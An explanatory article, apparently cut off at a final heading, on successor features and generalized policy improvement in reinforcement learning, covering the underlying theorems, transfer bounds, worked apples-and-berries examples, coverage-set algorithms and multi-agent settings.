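# Successor features and generalized policy improvement: transfer across reward functions, for one agent and for many

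## Reinforcement learning when the goal changes and the environment does not

Successor features and generalized policy improvement are two techniques in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They let a program that has learned to pursue several goals in an environment reuse that learning for a new goal in the same environment, sometimes without further training. A successor feature is a stored forecast of what a given way of behaving will bring about. Generalized policy improvement is a rule for choosing actions by comparing several such forecasts. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the two together, and later researchers have tried to extend them from a single learner to teams.

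### States, actions and values

An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives rewards, such as a program that moves a robot arm or sets a traffic light. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, which describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a next state *s′*, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. The transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state after each action in each state. States, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

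The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later reward counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, fixes how much less. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. (Some policies give probabilities over actions instead; the theory is much the same.) The usual measure for comparing policies is the action value Q^π(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. The action *a* need not be the one π prescribes, which makes Q^π useful for evaluating a single departure from the policy.

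Action values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here E is the average over the next states that the dynamics can produce. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of following π from the next state. Many learning algorithms use this equation to update their value estimates, a method called temporal difference learning. The agent stores the estimates in a table or a neural network, takes a step, and moves the estimate on the left slightly towards the sum on the right. It doesn't need to know p(s′ | s, a) because it only has to observe the next state.

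Once the agent has Q^π, it can usually improve on π with little computation by taking the action with the highest Q^π in every state. This new policy, π′, is "greedy" with respect to Q^π, and Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that it is at least as good as π from every state. To see why, suppose the agent takes the greedy action once and then goes back to π. Its expected return is the highest Q^π in that state, which is at least the expected return of following π from there. If it takes a second greedy action before going back, the same reasoning applies from the second state onwards, so two greedy steps are at least as good as one. Three are at least as good as two, and so on. Because of discounting, rewards in the distant future have almost no effect on the return, so following π′ forever is also at least as good as following π.

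The gain can be large. In one example, an agent on a four-by-four grid loses one point per move until it reaches either of two opposite corners, with no discounting. If it moves at random, it loses between 14 and 22 points on average, depending on where it starts. The policy that is greedy with respect to the random policy's values goes straight to the nearer corner and never loses more than 3 points.

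The theorem applies only when the values are correct and the environment is the one in which the agent measured them.

### What changes when the reward changes

In this literature, a task is one reward function in a fixed environment. The states, actions and dynamics stay the same across tasks, and only the reward differs. Barreto and colleagues give the examples of a producer of several goods whose production line is fairly stable while prices fluctuate a lot, and an animal that values food and water differently as it gets hungry or thirsty.

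Both cases have a simple mathematical form. Let φ be a list of measured quantities, the features, such as the number of each good sold at a given step. Let w be a list of weights, one for each feature, such as the prices. The reward is then the weighted sum

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ·w

and a new task is just a new w.

Suppose the producer makes tables and chairs, which sell for 3 and 5, and has a policy with a value of 170. Counting later sales at a discount, that value could come from 40 tables and 10 chairs or from 10 tables and 28 chairs. If the two prices swap, the policy is worth 230 in the first case and 134 in the second, but the producer cannot tell from the original value which case applies. A standard value function has this defect in every state. It multiplies what will happen by how much it is worth and adds up the results, and the two cannot be separated afterward.

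So the agent has to relearn, often for many states even when the reward changes in only one. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Predictive representations*, a review covering machine learning and neuroscience. The value of a state includes rewards from many steps ahead, so changing the reward in one place changes the value of every state from which the policy leads there.

An agent with a full model of the environment avoids this problem because it can put in the new rewards and compute the best policy afresh. However, this takes a lot of computation. Value iteration, a standard method, makes many sweeps over the states, and Carvalho and colleagues give the number of operations per sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 10 actions and 1,000 states, each sweep takes on the order of ten million operations. The agent also needs an accurate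 model, which is hard to learn in complicated environments. A useful middle ground would be to store a quantity that is nearly as quick to look up as a value but stays valid when the rewards change.

### Transfer, and transfer without further learning

Transfer means that learning on some tasks helps on others. Barreto and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an agent that has trained on a set of tasks must always do at least as well on any given task as it would have after training on only part of that set. They compare performance using the agent's policy right after it has learned the new weights w, before it has improved that policy on the new task.

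Zero-shot transfer means acting on a new task with no further learning on it. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) give the most careful definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, there is one environment and a family of reward functions, and the agent trains without any information about which rewards it will face later. At test time it receives a reward function and must produce a good policy. They rule out fine-tuning, because it uses new data, and explicit planning, because it works out new behaviour by reasoning over state transitions. They also rule out "substantial computation", though they admit that this boundary is blurry.

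Di Ventura and colleagues propose measuring how the computation needed to produce a policy grows with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. If it does not grow, the method is zero-shot in the strictest sense. An agent that searches through its stored policies needs more computation as the store grows, so it misses the strict standard, though it still only selects among behaviours it already has. The researchers leave open at what point such a search stops being zero-shot. That seems reasonable, since comparing ten stored policies takes far less computation than comparing ten million. Both searches are zero-shot in the looser sense, which requires only that the agent do no further learning on the new task.

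All of this requires somebody to tell the agent what the new task is. The producer can read the new prices off a list. Where no such list exists, the agent has to estimate w from examples of features and their rewards. This is an ordinary regression problem, much easier than learning values from scratch, but the agent does need to see some rewards.

### The successor representation

The idea of storing the forecast separately from the rewards goes back to Peter Dayan. In 1990, at the University of Edinburgh, he was working on a problem in which an agent has to find a goal on a grid with a barrier. Temporal difference learning solved the problem, but the agent learned nothing useful while there was no goal. Dayan pointed out in *Navigating through Temporal Difference* that rats, by contrast, learn almost as much about a maze when they wander through it without reward as when they are rewarded.

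To remedy this, he added units that predict how often the agent will be at each location in the future, with later visits discounted. The units can learn these predictions without a goal. The predictions also reflect how many steps the agent needs to get from one square to another, which can be many even for neighbouring squares if the barrier separates them. In his simulations, adding these units and 6,000 steps of exploration without reward clearly sped up later learning.

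Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, gave the idea its lasting name, the successor representation. The argument there is that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them. Written out, the successor representation of a policy π is a table with an entry for every pair of states:

M^π(s, x) = the expected discounted number of future visits to state x, starting from s and following π

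The value of a state under any reward function R is then a sum over the table's row for that state:

V^π(s) = Σₓ M^π(s, x) R(x)

A corridor with three states shows how this works. The agent goes from A to B to C, where the episode ends, and γ is 0.9. Starting from A, the entry for B is 1 and the entry for C is 0.9. If B costs 0.1 and C pays 1, the value of A is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. Should the payment at C go up to 2, the value of A becomes −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7, and the agent gets this from one multiplication and one addition without walking down the corridor again. (Authors differ on whether the starting state counts as a visit. The difference is one of bookkeeping.)

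In principle, the table M^π is no harder to learn than values. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which the reward is replaced by an indicator that the agent has just arrived at x, so the same temporal difference method applies, with one error for each state x instead of a single error.

The table does depend heavily on the policy. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. When the agent moves at random, most of its expected visits are close to where it starts, and the entry for one state on the way to the goal is 0.16. When the agent follows the best route to the goal, the entry for that same state is 0.66, and states off the route have entries of zero. Dayan had seen the same effect in his early simulations. After 2,000 iterations with reward, the agent took nearly the same path every time, and the predictions for everywhere else fell towards zero. The extra units then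 lost almost all their benefit, which Dayan called "a severe limitation".

The successor representation is also limited for transfer because it gives the value of an *old* policy under a *new* reward, not a good policy for the new reward. If someone moves the prize to a part of the maze that the old policy never enters, the table correctly shows that the old policy will not collect it. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) note in *Successor Feature Sets* that a value function is tied to one reward function, while successor features are tied to one policy or a list of policies. The original table also needs a finite set of distinct states, and the agent has to relearn large parts of it when the dynamics change.

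Barreto and colleagues avoided the need for a finite set of states by counting features instead. The producer then needs to forecast only two quantities, tables and chairs, however many states the factory has, and can use either a neural network or a lookup table to do so. If each feature marks one possible transition, the result is essentially Dayan's table. To avoid depending on a single policy, they proposed keeping several and combining them through generalized policy improvement.

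Successor features and generalized policy improvement both had partial precedents. In 1999, Bernstein reused old policies on new problems, but evaluated each policy again every time. In 2008, Mehta and colleagues also used rewards that were weighted sums of features, but their agent chose one stored policy at the start and kept it, whereas generalized policy improvement chooses again in every state.

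### Several agents in one environment

A team of n agents shares one environment and one state, and every agent acts at every step. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists all their actions, and the dynamics depend on the whole list. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, called that agent's local policy.

Multi-agent models differ in how much each agent can see. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) starts from the general case, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent gets only its own observations, so its local policy has to rely on its history of observations and actions. If every agent can see the full state, the model reduces to a multi-agent Markov decision process, which Boutilier described in 1996.

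Execution is centralized when one decision maker has every agent's information and picks the entire joint action, and decentralized when each agent picks its own action from the information it has. Training can also be centralized or decentralized, and it need not match execution. According to Amato, the most common arrangement is centralized training with decentralized execution. For example, engineers might train a city's traffic lights together in a simulator and then let each one run by itself. When all agents see the full state, a fixed joint policy produces the same behavior under either kind of execution, because each agent can look up its own part of the joint action and carry it out.

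Rewards also come in two forms. In Amato's account of cooperation, the team receives a single shared reward. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, use a finer version that suits changing goals better. Agent i has its own features φᵢ and weights wᵢ, and so its own reward φᵢ·wᵢ, and the team's value is the sum of its members' values. The agents still cooperate because they all try to raise this sum, but each agent's reward is now recorded separately. If each agent instead tried to raise only its own reward, the problem would be a game between them.

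When each agent has its own weights, a task can be homogeneous, with the same weights for every agent, or heterogeneous, with different weights for different agents. A single agent never faces a heterogeneous task. Zhao and Li have traffic signals in mind. The intersections and signal phases are the same every day, but the goal differs between rush hour and a quiet afternoon. At any given moment, a signal on a main road may also weight throughput, delay and queue length differently from one on a side road.

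## What is proved for one agent

Successor features rely on the assumption that every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, r = φ·w. This restricts which new tasks can be added, because the features have to stay the same. Any single task can satisfy the assumption, as Barreto and colleagues point out, because the reward itself could be one of the features.

For example, an agent gathers apples and berries for two steps, with a discount factor of 0.5, and then the episode ends. The features are the numbers of apples and berries it picks at each step.

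| State | Action | Apples | Berries | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | 3 | 0 | State 1 |
| Start | b | 0 | 2 | State 1 |
| Start | c | 0 | 0 | State 2 |
| State 1 | a | 1 | 0 | End |
| State 1 | b | 0 | 4 | End |
| State 2 | a | 6 | 0 | End |
| State 2 | b | 0 | 7 | End |
| State 2 | c | 5.5 | 5.5 | End |

The agent has already learned two policies. The apple policy is optimal for weights (1, 0), where only apples count, and it takes action a in every state. The berry policy is optimal for weights (0, 1) and always takes b. The new task has weights (1, 1), so an apple and a berry are worth the same.

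### Taking the weights out of the value

The action value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Replacing each reward with its weighted features gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the sum, and they are not random, so they come outside the average as well:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

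The successor features ψ^π(s, a) of action *a* in state *s* under policy π are a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is the expected discounted total of that feature if the agent takes *a* in *s* and then follows π. If the agent takes *a* at the start and then follows the apple policy, it picks 3 apples now and 1 apple a step later, so the successor features are (3 + 0.5 × 1, 0) = (3.5, 0). The agent can use these same successor features to compute the value under any weights. The value is 3.5 with weights (1, 1) and 7 with weights (2, 1).

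Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

This is the equation for action values with the features in place of the reward. In effect, the agent learns one value function for each feature, all for the same policy.

### Learning the two parts

An agent that knows neither w nor ψ can learn them by different methods. It can find w by regression, choosing the weights that minimize the average squared error (r − φ·w)². If the rewards contain no noise, the agent needs only as many observations as there are features, provided the observations are linearly independent. In the example, the agent can work out both weights from one reward for a basket of apples and one for a basket of berries.

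Learning ψ takes longer because it involves the future. After each transition, the agent computes the temporal difference error

φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a)

and moves ψ(s, a) a little in that direction. The action π(s′) in the formula is the one that π would choose, whether or not the agent actually takes it. An agent can therefore learn the successor features of one policy while following another, and can use the same experience to update the forecasts for several policies at once.

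The two parts are fully separate only while the policy stays fixed. An agent that is still looking for the best policy on a task uses w to choose the action π(s′), so the weights affect which ψ it learns. In one of their algorithms, Barreto and colleagues therefore store each ψ with the weights the agent used to learn it. The agent can then reconstruct the old policy by taking the action with the highest ψ·w under those weights, and continue refining that policy's ψ.

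### A forecast belongs to one policy

Suppose the agent takes action a at the start. Its successor features are (3.5, 0) if it then follows the apple policy, but (3, 2) if it then follows the berry policy, which picks 4 berries in state 1. The state, action and environment are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the later behaviour.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) use a similar case as an objection in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two tasks with identical transitions, where changing two of the rewards changes the best action in one state. The successor features of an earlier state also change, although its best action stays the same. Lehnert et al. conclude that successor features do not transfer from one optimal policy to another and can only serve as a starting point for more learning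 on a new task.

This holds for any single ψ. The identity Q = ψ·w transfers only the *evaluation* of a policy, which Barreto, Hou and colleagues call generalized policy evaluation (*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, 2020). But Lehnert and colleagues' algorithm kept only one set of successor features and overwrote it as the task changed, and an agent that keeps several sets can do more with them.

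### The generalized policy improvement theorem

Let π₁, …, πₙ be the policies in the library. For a new task w, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy, which takes one weighted sum for each. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is the policy that takes the action with the highest value in the whole collection:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

With 10 stored policies, 4 actions and 3 features, a decision takes 120 multiplications. The method is worthwhile because decisions take so little computation. Without successor features, the agent would have to evaluate ten old and possibly mediocre policies on each new task, and Barreto and colleagues concede that it could make better use of the same effort by improving one policy ten times.

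The theorem allows for errors. Suppose the agent has only estimates of the values, and each estimate is within ε of the true value for every state, action and stored policy. Then for every state and action,

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

If the values are exact, ε is zero and GPI is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

The proof for exact values extends the argument for ordinary policy improvement. Write Qmax(s, a) for the highest value that any stored policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. This is the return the agent would get if it took *a* and then committed itself for good to the most suitable stored policy, say πᵢ. Now let the agent reconsider once, in the next state s′. Policy πᵢ would take the action πᵢ(s′) there. The GPI action π(s′) has the highest Qmax of all actions in s′, so it is worth at least as much. Therefore

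E[ r + γQmax(s′, π(s′)) ] ≥ E[ r + γQ^πᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ] = Q^πᵢ(s, a)

The same inequality holds for every stored policy, so reconsidering once gives at least Qmax(s, a). Each further reconsideration does at least as well as the last, as in the proof for a single policy. An agent that reconsiders at every step follows GPI, so Q^π(s, a) ≥ Qmax(s, a).

With estimated values, each step of the argument loses a little. Let Q̃max be the highest *estimated* value, which is never more than ε away from Qmax. The agent now picks its actions by Q̃max, and the inequality becomes

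E[ r + γQ̃max(s′, π(s′)) ] ≥ Qmax(s, a) − γε ≥ Q̃max(s, a) − (1 + γ)ε

So each reconsideration can reduce the value by up to (1 + γ)ε. Later losses are discounted, so all the losses together come to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Replacing the estimated Q̃max with the true Qmax adds at most one more ε, which brings the total to 2ε/(1 − γ).

The penalty is 20ε at a discount factor of 0.9 and 200ε at 0.99. It is the same as for ordinary improvement of a single policy, and it does not grow with the number of stored policies. However, ε is the *largest* error in the library, so one badly learned forecast is enough to weaken the guarantee. In practice, taking a maximum adds to the problem because it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. Barreto and colleagues partly remedy this by continuing to update whichever stored forecast gave the maximum.

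Errors in ψ and in w both contribute to ε. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the agent estimates them as (1, 0.8), it values the successor features (3, 2) at 4.6 instead of 5. A longer horizon makes the entries of ψ larger, so a small error in the weights has a larger effect on the value.

The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is. Alver and Precup (2021) object in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* that merely matching a weak set of policies may not be very useful, and that the theorem does not help in choosing which policies to store.

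### What GPI finds and what it misses

On the new task, with weights (1, 1), the apple policy earns 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and the berry policy earns 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. At the start, the agent compares these values:

| First action | Value if the apple policy follows | Value if the berry policy follows |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | 5 |
| b | 2.5 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 3.5 |

The highest entry is 5, so GPI takes a. In state 1 it compares again and takes b, because 4 berries are worth more than 1 apple. It earns 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, more than either stored policy. The berry policy would never have picked the 3 apples, but its forecasts include what happens if the agent picks them and then goes for berries. This is why successor features cover every action, not only the one the policy prescribes.

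The episode is so short that ordinary improvement of either policy alone would also have found this plan. A library helps more when different policies are best in different places. In a long field with apples at the western end and berries at the eastern end, the apple policy does well from the west and the berry policy from the east. An agent that improves on the berry policy alone may move away from nearby apples, while an agent using GPI heads for whichever end is worth more from its current position. Barreto and colleagues note that GPI is strictly better than every stored policy when, as here, no single policy dominates the others. If one policy does dominate, GPI reduces to ordinary improvement of that policy.

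GPI can still fall short of the best policy. The best policy in the example takes c twice, which earns 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. At the start, the agent values c at only 3.5, because in state 2 the berry policy would pick 7 berries, the apple policy would pick 6 apples, and neither would take the mixed basket. The best policy departs from the stored policies twice in a row, but GPI's forecasts allow for only one departure before a stored policy takes over.

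GPI would choose correctly if it reached state 2, where the mixed basket is worth 11, against 6 and 7. But when the agent makes its forecasts at the start, it doesn't account for how well it will choose later. Barreto and colleagues describe the same limitation with a commuter who knows several routes to the office. The commuter can piece together a new route that stops at two cafés, but only if a route they already know leads from the first café to the second.

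More learning would solve the problem. If the agent learned the successor features of the GPI policy, it would find that taking c at the start leads to (2.75, 2.75), worth 5.5, and a second round of improvement would choose c. But the agent would have to do this learning on the new task, so the transfer would no longer be zero-shot.

Another solution is to plan a few steps ahead. *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a model of the environment. The agent searches through all courses of action h steps ahead and uses the best stored value only for what comes after. With h = 0, this is plain GPI. With h = 1, the agent in the example looks ahead to state 2, sees the basket worth 11, values c at 5.5 and chooses c.

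Alegre and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model, planning h steps ahead reduces the penalty for value errors from 2ε/(1 − γ) to 2γʰε/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, planning ten steps ahead reduces the penalty from 20ε to about 7ε. Model errors add a separate penalty that grows with h, so an agent with accurate value estimates and a poor model should not plan far ahead. Planning also takes more computation as the number of reachable states increases.

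*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor et al., 2022) likewise places GPI between greedy improvement of one policy and full planning. Its method moves closer to full planning by also evaluating policies that switch from one stored policy to another. This lets the agent compare more possible futures but, according to Alegre and colleagues, requires it to learn a separate predictive model for each stored policy.

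### How far GPI can fall short of the best policy

The GPI theorem compares the agent only with its own library. Barreto and colleagues' second theorem, the transfer bound, compares it with the best possible policy for the new task. The literature usually dates this bound to 2017, when the paper appeared at a conference. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for some earlier task wⱼ. If Q* is the value of the best policy for the new task w, then

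Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new task's weights and those of solved task j, and the minimum selects the closest solved task. Multiplying this distance by φmax, the length of the largest feature vector that one step can produce, gives the largest difference in reward that the difference in weights could cause at one step. The term ε is again the largest error in the estimated values, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the possible losses over all future steps.

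To prove the bound, let δ be the largest difference in reward between the new task and an old one at any single step. If the agent follows the old task's best policy on the new task, each reward changes by at most δ, so the policy's value changes by at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). The best achievable values on the two tasks also differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). The old policy therefore falls short of the best policy for the new task by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). GPI is at least as good as the old policy, apart from the penalty for value errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ is at most φmax × ‖w − wⱼ‖. This argument applies to every solved task, so the bound holds for the nearest one.

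In the apples-and-berries example, the largest feature vector is (5.5, 5.5), which has length 7.8. The new weights (1, 1) are at distance 1 from both solved tasks, and the values are exact. The bound on the loss is therefore 4 × 7.8 × 1, or about 31, while the actual loss is 0.5. (This loss is in the return from a state. The theorem is about action values, but the same proof covers both.) The worst plan in the example earns 2.5, only 3 less than the best, so the bound doesn't rule out any plan.

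The bound is loose partly because it uses φmax, which treats every step as if it offered the largest basket and the difference in weights counted in full against the agent. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) proves a version that uses the difference in rewards directly. With an extra term, it also covers rewards that the features can't express exactly. In the example, this version gives 24, which is still far too high.

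The bound also does not reflect any gain from GPI's combining of policies. The proof uses only the fact that GPI is no worse than the nearest stored policy, so with exact values the same bound holds for an agent that follows only that policy.

Distance between weights can also be misleading. Alver and Precup note that multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. However, it moves the task far from the one the agent has solved. A stored policy for weights (1, 0) is optimal for (10, 0), but the bound still allows a loss of 280.

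The bound proves that the loss shrinks to zero as the new task approaches a solved one, as long as the values are exact. Barreto and colleagues suggest using this to build a library with a guarantee for every task, by solving enough tasks that every possible w is close to at least one of them. The number of tasks required quickly becomes unreasonable. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 in the example for all weights between 0 and 1, the agent would need a solved task within 0.016 of every point. A square grid that meets this requirement has 44 × 44 = 1,936 tasks, although the example has only 18 different policies. With just the apple and berry policies, GPI never loses more than 0.6 in that range.

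Alver and Precup take the bound to imply that, in general, GPI is sure to be optimal only if the library contains the best policy for every possible w, which they call impractical because there are infinitely many values of w. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because in an environment with finitely many states and actions, a finite number of policies is enough to include a best one for every w. But the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the practical difficulty remains.

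Both theorems also require the new task to have the same dynamics as the old ones. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, relax this for environments whose transition probabilities are themselves weighted sums of known components, such as the effects of different wind conditions on a drone. Let p be the dynamics weights of the new task and q those of an old one. Their bound contains the quantity

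κ = min(2, L‖p − q‖)

where L is a constant that depends on the components. κ limits how much the probabilities of the next state can differ between the two tasks, added up over all next states. The 2 is there because two probability distributions can never differ by more than that in total.

The changed dynamics add two terms to the original bound. One covers the mismatch between the new task and the best-matching old one. The other arises because the agent can correct a stored forecast for the new dynamics only at the first transition, so the rest of the forecast still reflects the old dynamics. Both terms shrink to zero as the dynamics of the old tasks approach those of the new one, and in that limit Nikulski and colleagues recover the original bound.

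## What is proved about the stored policies and the features

If solved tasks are spread evenly over the space of weights, as the transfer bound suggests, most of them share a best policy with their neighbours, so solving them all is wasteful. Searching for the policies themselves, and storing a policy only if it is the best one for some weights, is more efficient.

### A best policy for every set of weights

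Let ψ^π be the successor features of policy π from the start state, when the agent follows π from its first action. (If the start state is random, ψ^π is the average over start states.) The value of π on a task w is then ψ^π·w. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best policy for every w. Each member π is there because, for some w,

ψ^π·w ≥ ψ^π′·w for every other policy π′

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that GPI is optimal on every task w if its library is a convex coverage set and its values are exact. This follows because the library contains an optimal policy for w, and GPI is at least as good as every policy in the library.

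The theorem covers only the return from the start state. A policy can belong to the set because of what it does along its usual route and still behave badly in states it never visits.

Alegre and colleagues also restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and say that this loses no generality. That is true of the sum, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the best policy, but non-negative weights exclude every task in which the agent should avoid something. A designer can include these tasks by adding the negative of each feature as an extra feature, which doubles the number of features.

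### Finding the coverage set

Convex coverage sets come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several objectives, such as speed and safety, and a user decides later how to trade them off. Alegre and colleagues show that transfer with successor features is the same problem, with each feature as an objective. They could therefore adapt optimistic linear support, an existing algorithm that chooses which task to solve next.

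The apples-and-berries example has seven possible plans from the start, with successor features (3.5, 0), (3, 2), (0.5, 2), (0, 4), (3, 0), (0, 3.5) and (2.75, 2.75). The algorithm isn't given this list. It can only pick weights, solve the task by ordinary reinforcement learning and record the successor features of the policy it finds.

It begins with the extreme weights, which put everything on one feature. Weights (1, 0) give the apple policy, whose successor features are (3.5, 0), and weights (0, 1) give the berry policy, whose successor features are (0, 4). The two policies are equally good where 3.5w₁ = 4w₂, at about (0.53, 0.47). This is a corner weight, a point where the best stored policy changes. The apple policy is better when apples have more weight than this, and the berry policy is better when they have less.

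The algorithm only needs to check corners. Between two neighbouring corners, one stored policy is the best in the library, so the library's value changes along a straight line. The best achievable value is the maximum of many such lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two values is therefore largest at one of the two corners. If the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere, and the library is complete.

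At (0.53, 0.47), both stored policies are worth 1.87. The best policy takes the mixed basket and is worth 2.75, so the algorithm stores (2.75, 2.75). This creates two new corners, at about (0.31, 0.69) and (0.79, 0.21).

To choose between corners, the algorithm computes the most it could gain at each one. Between two tasks that the agent has already solved, the optimal value can't rise above the straight line joining the optimal values at those tasks. At (0.31, 0.69) that line is at 3.27, so the gain over the stored 2.75 is at most 0.52. At (0.79, 0.21) the gain is at most 0.41. The algorithm solves (0.31, 0.69) first and finds nothing better than what it has. It then solves (0.79, 0.21) and finds (3, 2).

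| Weights solved | Best stored value | Best achievable value | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | 3.5 | (3.5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | (0, 4) |
| (0.53, 0.47) | 1.87 | 2.75 | (2.75, 2.75) |
| (0.31, 0.69) | 2.75 | 2.75 | none |
| (0.79, 0.21) | 2.75 | 2.79 | (3, 2) |
| (0.80, 0.20) | 2.80 | 2.80 | none |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 2.75 | 2.75 | none |

Adding (3, 2) creates the last two corners in the table. Neither brings an improvement, so the algorithm stops with four policies after solving seven tasks. The other three plans are never the best for non-negative weights, but they would matter if fruit could have negative weights. With weights (−1, −1), the best plan is (0.5, 2), which the coverage set leaves out.

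An agent can also stop before its library is complete. After three tasks, the library is guaranteed to lose at most 0.52 on any weights in the range, while the 2017 transfer bound allows a loss of about 12 for the same library. Alegre and colleagues prove that the loss of GPI with an incomplete library is at most the smaller of the two bounds.

### How large the set becomes

Coverage sets often grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose an agent walks past ten stalls and takes one of two goods at each, and no two stalls sell the same goods. There are 20 features, one for each good, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of shopping, each of which is the single best choice for some weights. The number of corner weights, and so the number of tasks to solve, can also grow exponentially.

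However, a coverage set is often more than GPI needs. In the stall example, GPI finds the best purchases for any weights with a single stored policy, because the choice at one stall doesn't affect what the agent finds at the next. In the apples-and-berries example it also needs only one, the policy that is best for equal weights. That policy takes the mixed basket, and its successor features at the start are (3, 2) for action a, (0, 4) for b and (2.75, 2.75) for c. GPI therefore takes b if apples have less than about 0.31 of the weight, c if they have between 0.31 and 0.75, and a if they have more. After a, it compares again in state 1 and picks the apple instead of the berries if apples have more than 0.8 of the weight. The result is the best plan for any non-negative weights. The algorithm still stores four policies, because it looks for gaps in the value of the best *single* policy.

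The same thing happened in one of Alegre and colleagues' experiments, in which a submarine on a grid looks for treasure and receives a penalty for every step. The coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. GPI was optimal for all weights after three iterations of the algorithm, but the library did not contain the whole coverage set until the thirteenth.

### One policy for each feature

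Alver and Precup keep the library small by making stronger assumptions. They require transitions to be deterministic and each feature to be either zero or a fixed positive amount at any step. The agent must also be able to collect everything that counts towards one feature without touching what counts towards the others. They call such features independent. Items in separate cells of an open grid are a typical example.

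The agent then learns one policy per feature, so with 20 features the library has 20 policies. Each policy learns to collect only its own feature by training with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. The negative weights are necessary because an agent with a weight of zero on berries has no reason to avoid them. Alver and Precup prove that GPI with these policies collects the highest possible total reward on every task, including tasks with negative weights.

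"Total reward" here means the undiscounted sum, so the guarantee doesn't depend on speed. An agent that collects all the apples in 40 steps satisfies it as well as one that needs 20. When Alegre and colleagues tried this library in a discounted environment with four connected rooms, it did poorly, and they believe the discounting was the reason. The assumption of independence also excludes anything like the mixed basket, which contains both fruits at once and where GPI fell short with the apple and berry policies.

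### All policies at once

Brantley and colleagues' successor feature set contains the successor features of every possible policy, so they don't choose a library. They compute the set backwards from the end of the episode.

In state 1 of the example, the agent can get (1, 0) or (0, 4). By choosing at random, it can achieve any point on the line between them on average. In state 2, the achievable outcomes form a triangle with corners (6, 0), (0, 7) and (5.5, 5.5). To find what is achievable from the start, the agent multiplies the next state's set by the discount factor and adds the features of the first action, for each first action. Action a turns the line for state 1 into a line from (3.5, 0) to (3, 2), and action c turns the triangle into one half the size. The successor feature set at the start is the smallest convex shape that contains the results for all three actions. It has seven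 corners, one for each plan, and the four on its upper right side are the coverage set.

In general, this calculation is a Bellman equation in which the unknown is a set instead of a number. Brantley and colleagues prove that repeating it converges. Given any weights, including negative ones, the agent acts optimally from every state by finding the point in the set with the highest value and taking the action that leads there. The method also works when the agent sees only part of the state.

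It requires an accurate model of the environment, and an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep only the outermost points in a limited number of directions. They tested this on small problems, such as an 18-by-18 grid. Some error always remained in directions they had not optimized for, and it was larger with more features or when the agent could see less.

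### Weights that change from state to state

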